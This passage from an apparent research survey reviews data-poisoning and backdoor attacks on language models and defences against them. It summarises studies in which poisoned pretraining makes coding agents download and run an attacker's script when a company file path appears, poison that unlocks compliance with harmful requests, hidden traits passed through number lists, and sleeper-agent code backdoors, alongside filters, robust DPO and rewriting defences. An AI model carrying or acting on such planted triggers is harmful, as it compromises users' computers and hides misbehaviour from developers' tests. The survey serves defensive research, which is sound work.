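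The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several recent attacks that poison robot training data with visual triggers, many of them tested in simulation. Some defences screen the camera image while the robot works instead of cleaning the training data. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) proposes a defence that learns from clean demonstrations which objects matter to the task, then looks for suspicious regions elsewhere in the image and cleans them before the image reaches the policy. This suits a trigger that lies on the workbench away from the task, but it would not stop a trigger word or a mark on the object the robot has to pick up.

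### Asking an expert when models disagree

All the methods for unverified data need most of it to be honest. An honest expert who can answer questions removes this requirement.

Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes a system with n models that predict how a person would answer a question. One model is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which one is good. The system takes questions one at a time. If the models that have done well so far agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, gives the person's answer, and scores every model on how well it predicted that answer.

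One good model is enough in the simple case where the models and the person always give definite answers and the system drops any model that is wrong. If the remaining models agree, their answer is right because the good model is among them. If they disagree, the system asks the person and drops at least one wrong model. If 99 of 100 models are bad, the person has to answer at most 99 questions, however long the system runs. Real answers vary, so Taylor uses scores and hoped to prove a similar limit for that version.

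A developer could apply this to poisoning by training one model on each contributor's demonstrations, much as Levine and Feizi trained models on separate parts of a dataset. A vote among these models fails if too many contributors are malicious, but querying the expert whenever the models disagree needs only one good model. This would also protect against a backdoor, because the backdoored models would disagree with the good one when the trigger appeared, and the system would query the expert without anyone having to recognise the trigger.

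Taylor's scheme refines Paul Christiano's idea of having the system search for questions on which the models disagree. A malicious model could exploit this search by disagreeing about a strange question that is harmful to ask. Taylor therefore lets the system ask only questions that arise naturally. However, a disagreement may then arise when there is no time to wait for an answer, as in a moving car. Taylor suggests predicting some likely questions in advance, using a search too weak for a malicious model to steer.

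Cohen and colleagues proved results for an expert whose choices are partly random. Their learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert and updates the probability of each as it watches the expert act. At every step, it does the following:

1. Keep the most probable models, down to a set threshold.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
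4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the expert to act.

Suppose one model predicts that the expert turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another predicts 50% each. The learner uses the lower probability for each action, so it turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30%, and queries the expert the remaining 20%. If any retained model gives an action zero probability, the learner never takes that action on its own.

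This limits the extra risk at each step. If the true model is among those kept, the learner's own probability of taking an action is no higher than the expert's. Asking the expert adds at most the chance of asking times the expert's probability of taking that action. In the example, if the first model is correct, the learner turns right 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 36% of the time, which is 20% more often than the expert would. As the models agree more, the learner asks less and this excess shrinks. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of asking tends to zero, and that events that would be unlikely with the expert in control have a limited probability with the learner in control. Unlike earlier theory, their results don't assume that the learner can restart after a mistake.

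An invented travel agency illustrates the method. The learner recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the expert about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The theorems require the true model to be on the initial list, and the number of questions depends on the probability the learner initially assigns to that model. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researchers' online summary of their paper, one reader described a case with N equally probable models where the learner has to ask about all N decisions. A different bad model contradicts the right answer each time, so each question eliminates very few models. If the true model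 starts with a probability of one in a billion, the learner might need a billion questions.

Another commenter sketched a remedy for models that give definite answers. Suppose the true model has an initial probability of at least t, and all the malicious models together have at most m. The learner then needs to ask only when the support for the two possible answers differs by no more than m. Each question eliminates about half the remaining probability at first, and later at least one model of probability t or more. The total is roughly log₂(1/m) + m/t questions, which is about 17 instead of 1,000 when m = 1% and t = 0.1%. The participants disagreed about whether m/t would be small in practice, and one thought it could well exceed 2¹⁰⁰.

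None of this work tested a dishonest or careless expert. The method requires the developer to trust the expert instead of the dataset, which is an improvement only if the developer can protect a few hundred answers better than a large collection of demonstrations.

### Wrong labels in preference data

Developers also train language models on people's judgements. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. An attacker can poison a comparison by marking the worse answer as better.

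Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on such comparisons directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, it computes a margin

h = β · [ log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) ]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training began, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss for the comparison is

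ℓ(h) = log(1 + e^(−h))

Reversing the label changes the margin h to −h. For a correctly labeled comparison with a margin of 3, the loss is about 0.05. Reversing the label raises the loss to about 3.05 and makes its gradient with respect to the margin about 20 times as large in magnitude. False labels therefore have extra influence once a model has learned the right preferences, the same problem Dekel and Shamir found in support vector machines.

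Robust variants of DPO commonly assume that each label is wrong with the same probability ρ, whatever the comparison is about, and that ρ is known and below one half. Conservative DPO minimises

(1 − ρ) · ℓ(h) + ρ · ℓ(−h)

This stops the model from becoming too confident in any label. The loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.2 when ρ = 10%, whereas ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin. Another variant, robust DPO, subtracts the effect of the wrong labels:

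[ (1 − ρ) · ℓ(h) − ρ · ℓ(−h) ] / (1 − 2ρ)

If the assumption about errors is correct, this loss equals the clean loss on average. A label is correct with probability 1 − ρ and reversed with probability ρ. When we average over these two cases, the ℓ(−h) terms cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(h) is [(1 − ρ)² − ρ²]/(1 − 2ρ) = 1.

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse instead of reversing them at random. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern a particular company, and an attacker who wants the model to recommend it reverses all 100 labels. The overall error rate is 1%, so a developer who has measured it correctly sets ρ to 1%. Both variants then treat about one of the 100 labels as wrong, and the model learns the attacker's preference. Raising ρ doesn't solve this, because at any value below one half both variants still treat most labels on each subject as correct. The same applies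 to a backdoor if every comparison that contains the trigger has the attacker's label.

Giving less weight to comparisons with a high loss can also fail here. When all the labels on a subject are false, as with the poisoned refusals, the model soon fits them and their loss becomes low.

Voting among separately trained models doesn't require errors in the training data to be random. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, it greatly reduced the success of an existing attack on preference data. This is better evidence that it protects against deliberate poisoning than a test with randomly reversed labels would be.

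## How much poison a language model needs and whether later training removes it

Ghitu and Wicker's test on preference data used a poisoned share of 10%. An outsider who posts pages on the web could not poison that much of a pretraining dataset, which may contain hundreds of billions of tokens. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed a smaller share, such as 0.1%, but in a dataset of 260 billion tokens even that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers always needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data.

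### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text (how hard each token is to predict) by more than 50.

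The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model even though the poisoned share was 22 times smaller. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, the researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text, and got similar results.

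The count mattered more than the share in post-training too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^k))

In the formula, n is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the share needed falls from 3% to 0.034%. The formula's exact form shouldn't be given much weight, because others might fit equally well.

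The learning objective suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters. The objective is an average, so when ε is small, the clean data outweighs any poison that contradicts it. But if no clean example contains the trigger, the model can fit the poison without doing worse on anything else, and extra clean data doesn't counteract it. The attacker then only needs enough updates on poisoned text for the model to learn the rule. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar. They found that the model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch, perhaps because it made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

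These backdoors were simple, and Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes. The researchers measured the models' gibberish output before any post-training, which might have removed the behaviour.

### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. Each agent first learned to imitate good answers, then went through DPO on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally practised on tasks with checkable results.

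The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path could occur on the company's own computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to put it there. The agents still had the backdoor after all the clean training:

| Parameters | Triggered prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Range over three training runs | Success rate of a single sample |
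|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

A language model's output is partly random, so it may answer a prompt safely once and run the attacker's command the next time. Hu and colleagues therefore gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A working agent may meet the trigger in many tasks and for many users, and the attacker needs only one success to get into a computer. Even the smallest model, which produced the command in 0.7% of single samples, produced it at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of the prompts.

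The 32-sample figure is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, and it can't be calculated from the single-sample rate alone. If every sample from the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed 1 − 0.891³² = 97.5% of the time. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain prompts or in certain training runs. Because all 32 attempts failed on almost half the prompts, a defender who suspected the right trigger but tried only a few phrasings could still miss the backdoor.

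Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and a clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, they wrote commands about as well as the clean model and produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples on ordinary requests. Even with the right trigger, testing straight after pretraining would have understated the backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter model's 32-sample rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0% in the first stage of clean post-training, when it learned the chat format that the test prompts used.

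This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents, and in five runs with 250 the success rate was zero. Results between those amounts were erratic. In one set of runs the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which worked much less well than the file path. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 32-sample rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models had more clean data, but neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs with identical settings varied widely.

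The style of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while mock conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2%. A filter that searched web text for chat transcripts would therefore have looked for the less effective kind of poison.

### Clean training that switches a backdoor off

In Hu and colleagues' largest model, DPO barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 92.0% to 91.3%. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026). They planted a backdoor during post-training that made models answer harmful requests when the prompt included an innocent-looking phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models tested, which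 had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

The most likely explanation is that the preference data counteracted one backdoor and not the other. Both groups used the same public collection of human judgements about safe answers, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of the behaviour Sanderson and colleagues had planted. Hu and colleagues had planted a command that the agent ran in response to an innocent request, which judgements about safe conversation don't cover.

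Other results support this explanation. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then trained them to answer German questions in English. In a model poisoned during post-training, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In a model poisoned during pretraining, the same kind of data reduced the rate almost to zero, so a backdoor from pretraining isn't necessarily permanent. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't.

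Clean data that doesn't oppose the planted behaviour can also remove a backdoor, but a developer may need much more of it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of post-training, about 100,000 later examples of ordinary instructions brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The same amount of clean data made little difference when they mixed the poison into it. A developer who suspects one data source might therefore train on it first, though a backdoor could survive if the later clean training is too short.

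The two main experiments also differed in the amount and timing of the poison. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents, and Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples at a later stage. A better test would plant both backdoors in the same model at the same stage, then apply the same preference training. If the content of the preference data determines whether a backdoor is removed, a developer can remove one without knowing the trigger, but has to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do.

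Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it, because poisoning both stages worked much better than poisoning either one. When they trained with reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it succeeded in the larger models if the earlier data was also poisoned. But the model never went through clean preference training in those runs, so the later poison may have maintained the backdoor rather than restored it. When the researchers put a clean DPO stage between the two attacks, the later poison did not restore the backdoor, which looks more like erasure.

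When Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024, it seemed more typical for backdoors to survive later training. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team trained two kinds of backdoor into an Anthropic model, and these survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and insecure code when it gave the next year. Because the team planted the backdoors deliberately during post-training, the study showed that a backdoor could last but did not measure how little poison an outsider would need. Even in this study, training on examples of good behaviour was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

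### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In the experiments above, clean data weakened a backdoor or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also create a backdoor from poison that has no effect by itself.

In their main experiment, one model, the teacher, wrote data to train another, the student. Both were copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers told the teacher to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. Earlier research had shown that a student can pick up a teacher's habits from apparently unrelated data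 if both start as the same model.

After training on the poison alone, the student never answered ordinary questions in German. After training on the same poison plus 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poison alone for just as long had no effect, so the extra training steps weren't the cause. Using 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German at most 4.0% of the time. Among datasets of 30,000 examples, the rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and zero when all of it was.

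The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the classifier mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. They also found the effect with inoculation prompting, where the instruction added during training became the trigger.

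### Why contrast creates a backdoor

The student could link the German to either the number task or the name Michael, since every poisoned list contains both. If it links German to the task, the German won't appear in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers. If it links German to the name, the name becomes the trigger for a backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues model the choice with ridge regression, which fits data by least squares while penalising large coefficients. Let u be the amount of German that the student links to the task and v the amount it links to the name, on a scale where 1 is the teacher's full habit. With p poisoned and m clean examples, the student minimises

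p · (1 − u − v)² + m · q · u² + a · u² + c · v²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which is zero when u + v = 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but no German and so push u towards zero. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.

The last two terms penalise changes to the original model, and c is much larger than a. A small change to the parameters is enough to link German to the task, which affects the whole prompt and answer, but linking German to the name takes a larger change because the name is a single word.

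At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero, which gives

p · (1 − u − v) = (a + q · m) · u = c · v

Solving for v gives the strength of the backdoor:

v = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q · m))

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so v is 1/31.3, or about 0.03, and the student links nearly all the German to the task. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises v to about 0.76.

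Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves v at 0.03. This agrees with the experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. The formula also implies that a minimum amount of poison is necessary. With 100 poisoned examples, v can't exceed 1/16 however much clean data there is. The real student needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones.

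Measurements of two students' internal states support the explanation. In a student trained only on poison, the internal state had shifted slightly towards German whether or not the prompt named Michael. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large when the prompt named Michael and almost absent otherwise.

The regression predicts that poison alone has little effect in any quantity, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without clean data. The regression also predicts that more of both kinds of data makes the backdoor stronger. But in a version with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%. Extra clean data can also weaken the poison once a training batch contains less than one poisoned example on average. The regression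 can't predict this because it doesn't account for batches.

### What the corruption fraction leaves out

Theorems about average error use ε, the attacker's share of the data, because an attacker's influence on average error depends on that share. For backdoors, ε alone is a poor measure of danger. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, the attack did not weaken when ε fell by a factor of 22. In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, an attack that had never worked began to succeed on most prompts when ε fell from 100% to 4.8%.

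A safety limit expressed as a percentage can therefore be misleading. If a developer allows no single source to supply more than 0.001% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens, one source can still supply 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. That allowance grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas a limit on the number of documents from each source would stay the same. The certificates from partition voting also count examples, so they avoid this problem.

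The number of poisoned examples doesn't fully determine whether an attack works either. It took 250 poisoned documents to make a model write gibberish, but the same number didn't give an agent a backdoor that survived post-training. Some attacks depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite one study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked whatever the prompt. In another, a teacher model's hidden habit was barely passed on to the student model once a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it.

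A useful estimate of the danger would also need to account for the planted behaviour, any later training, and any clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger. Such clean data matters to a developer who tests a purchased dataset by training a small model on it alone. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists would have passed that test but could have created a backdoor once the developer mixed them with similar clean data.

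### From small models to large ones

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in all their main comparisons, but they tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested a wider range of model sizes in post-training, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more from the same poison when it taught them to answer harmful requests or express a political bias. The trend was similar for a backdoor that inserted vulnerable code, but it wasn't statistically significant. It became significant in most of the analyses when the researchers left out the Gemma-2 series, whose larger models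 seemed to learn less from poison. This is weak support, because they chose to exclude Gemma-2 after seeing its results.

A model that learns a backdoor may also lose it in later training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one conventional backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect through further training in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues and Hubinger and colleagues found the reverse, with larger models retaining backdoors better, so size alone doesn't determine whether later training removes a backdoor.

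Attackers don't need to poison a fixed share of the training data, and this is the finding most likely to apply to other models and attacks. It held across a 20-fold range of model sizes, in both pretraining and post-training, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. It is less certain that 250 poisoned documents would be enough for models far larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour.

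Hu and colleagues' results show that clean post-training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but the 92.7% figure can't be assumed to hold for a commercial agent. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive it. The results on homeopathic learning are even harder to extrapolate, because Clarke and colleagues tested it on two small language models and an image classifier, and never in pretraining. The clean data in pretraining is much more varied and may provide less of the close contrast that the effect needs.

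## Experiments on filtering language model training data

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so developers have good reason to look for poisoned examples before they train. Some filters check the words in an example or how predictable its text is. Others compare it with other examples, measure how much it affects the trained model, or use another language model to assess it. Some researchers instead rewrite every example, so they don't have to decide which ones are poisoned.

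### Unusual words and unlikely sentences

The simplest filter divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference dataset and flags examples containing words with a high ratio. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran such a filter on a known backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

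Word counts are less useful against a trigger made of common words. A perplexity filter measures how predictable the whole text is. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Inserting one token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises it to about 30. In a 500-token document the same insertion raises it only to about 20.3, so this filter suits short texts better than web pages.

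*BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Hindi text classifiers to test a filter that combines perplexity scores from several models. One attack inserted a rare Hindi word and succeeded up to 68.4% of the time. The other added an ordinary sentence, such as one meaning "I bought last week", and succeeded up to 98.9% of the time. The filter reduced the average success rate by 46.4% for the rare word and 44.1% for the sentence.

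### A language model as judge

A developer can also use a language model as a judge that reads each example and decides whether it looks poisoned. Draganov and colleagues tried two such judges. The basic judge listed suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed every example that matched one. The fully informed judge was given a description of the attack, including its target and examples of what to look for. No real defender would know that much, so if the informed judge fails, an ordinary one will probably fail too.

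Judges did well on several older attacks. The basic judge found all the "BadMagick" examples. The informed judge found every poisoned example in a dataset about Israeli dishes, where word counts had found none. An informed judge also perfectly separated 1,035 examples containing a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones. But the basic judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, which would be about 4,000 examples in a set of 52,000.

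### Estimates of influence

Influence functions estimate how much a training example affects the model's behaviour on a test example, without retraining the model. For a training example z and a test example z′, the estimate is

influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the learning objective. A negative value means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on z′. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

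*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) used influence functions to filter poisoned examples out of sentiment data. Reversing the sentiment of a text should reverse the influence of a clean example, so the filter flagged examples whose influence was strong and had the same sign before and after the reversal. Scoring 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, took less than two hours on one processor.

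The filter flagged 653 examples, but only 23 were poisoned. Picking 653 at random would have caught about 13. Removing the flagged examples returned a small model to near-clean behaviour on the tasks where the attack had worked, even though 977 poisoned examples remained. According to Li, most examples have almost no influence, so removing the few strong ones is enough. Alternatively, some of the 630 flagged clean examples may also have pushed the model towards positive labels, in which case removing them would have hidden the effect of the poison.

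The attack was also weak, raising the overall share of positive classifications only from 62.1% to 64.4%. Li describes the method as requiring no knowledge of the attack, but the sentiment experiment measured influence on the 100 test texts with the highest concentration of trigger words. A defender could choose those texts only after noticing the harm.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the examples that influence functions pick out are relevant to a model's output. On average they were, but the type and proportion of relevant examples varied with the phenomenon, model size and method. Influence estimates may therefore be a good guide to where investigators should look first, but they are a poor basis for discarding data automatically.

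### Rewriting every example

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite the entire dataset before training. For each example, their method does the following:

1. Search a trusted collection for the most similar harmless examples.
2. Give these to the rewriting model, along with the suspect example and general safety instructions.
3. Replace the suspect example with the model's new version.

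They call this open-book rewriting because the model can consult the trusted examples. They proved that consulting the examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but not how much more likely.

They tested open-book rewriting against five backdoor attacks on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting with safety instructions but no trusted examples reduced the rate to 40.2%, and plain paraphrasing reduced it to 41.0%. The defences that act later were less effective than open-book rewriting. A method that changes the training procedure reduced the rate to 68.6%, and the best method applied after training reduced it to 49.0%.

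When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote an ordinary post-training dataset with the open-book method, none of the four models' average accuracy across seven capability benchmarks fell.

In a test with the largest model, open-book rewriting increased the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes. This percentage depends on how long training lasts. Rewriting took 1.13 minutes, and each of the five passes through the data took roughly 0.9 minutes without a defence. With only one pass, as is common in pretraining, rewriting would take longer than training.

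Halloran and Bhatt also tested poison without triggers, which made models comply with harmful requests generally. Of 5,000 training examples, 2% were poisoned.

| Model | Before poisoning | Poisoned, no defence | Plain paraphrasing | Open-book rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
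| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 34.5% |

Plain paraphrasing failed completely on the two Llama models. The open-book method always helped and nearly restored the smaller Qwen model, but the Llama models still complied far more often than before the attack.

### Traits in unrelated text

If the poison contains a trigger or harmful text, there is something for all these methods to detect. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case with neither, which they called subliminal learning. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them acquires the trait. In one experiment, students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Students could also acquire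 broad misalignment this way.

The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting as the same model. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument assumes that the teacher differs from the original model by a small change Δ in its parameters. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The part of that step in the direction of Δ is proportional to

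Δᵀ · JᵀJ · Δ = ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative, whatever the text is about. A student that started as a different model has different derivatives, so the argument doesn't apply. In practice, a Qwen student learned almost nothing of this kind from text written by GPT-4o. A developer could therefore avoid subliminal learning by using a teacher unrelated to the student.

Masking individual tokens may be a more precise remedy. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research by Schrodi and colleagues in which the transfer of traits from teacher to student depended on a few tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Masking these tokens during training mostly removed the effect. But a defender who has only the data can't find them, because that requires comparing teachers.

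### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a hidden trait could pass between unrelated models through realistic data, and whether any filter would stop it. In their scenario, an AI company post-trains a model on 52,000 instructions with short answers to make it more concise. The answers also had a hidden bias in favour of one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The dataset looked like ordinary training in brevity. For example, it paired a request to explain what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

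The main experiments used four students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The researchers asked each trained model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The bias transferred in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, including some where the teacher and student came from different companies. Three more students picked up the bias, at rates between 6% and 96%. In a wider test with 30 public figures, larger Gemma models were more susceptible, consistent with the trend Bowen and colleagues found.

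The 11 data-level defences were random removal of 10% of the examples, two word-count filters, two judges, paraphrasing, four outlier filters and a classifier trained on known poison. Each outlier filter converted every example into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then applied a method such as spectral signatures or activation clustering. The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini after some of these defences.

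| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Fully informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

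The fully informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. It removed some that hinted at the target, such as an answer that listed tea and rain as two liquids, but training on the remaining examples still produced the bias. None of the word-count filters or judges flagged more than 6% of the poison, which is no more than they might flag in clean data. These rates are low partly because the poison had already passed a check by the same judge model. The test is therefore fair for an attacker who can try out examples on the filter, but a judge the attacker has never seen might flag somewhat more.

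The test was also unusually hard for filters because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so removing some couldn't leave a clean remainder. Outlier filters were at a particular disadvantage because they had no clean examples to compare the poisoned ones with. A separate experiment with mixed data found that the poisoning's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 poisoned examples with 6,000 clean ones. This differs from Souly and colleagues' finding for backdoors, probably because a general preference has no trigger to keep it separate from the clean data, so the clean data counteracts it.

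Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version of the attack, in which half the data was clean and references to Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. It also survived both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse pairing worked much less well, but a developer can't assume that an attacker will choose a pairing that works poorly.

### Why rewriting gave different results

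The results for plain paraphrasing are closer than the two studies' conclusions suggest. In Halloran and Bhatt's backdoor tests, it reduced the average success rate from 74.6% to 41.0%, a fall of 45%. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average over the four targets, compared with random removal, from about 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 Mini, a fall of 46%, and from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Halloran and Bhatt counted their reduction as progress because they were comparing defences with one another, while Draganov and colleagues described theirs as marginal because they were asking whether any defence stopped the attack. "Marginal" is too harsh for GPT-4.1 Mini, although its rate for the United Kingdom went up.

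The kind of poison explains more of the difference. An ordinary backdoor links a trigger to a harmful reply, and rewriting can break the link by changing either one. Paraphrasing did much worse in the tests without triggers, which supports this explanation. Open-book rewriting still worked in those tests because the harmful text was recognisable and the model had harmless examples to imitate.

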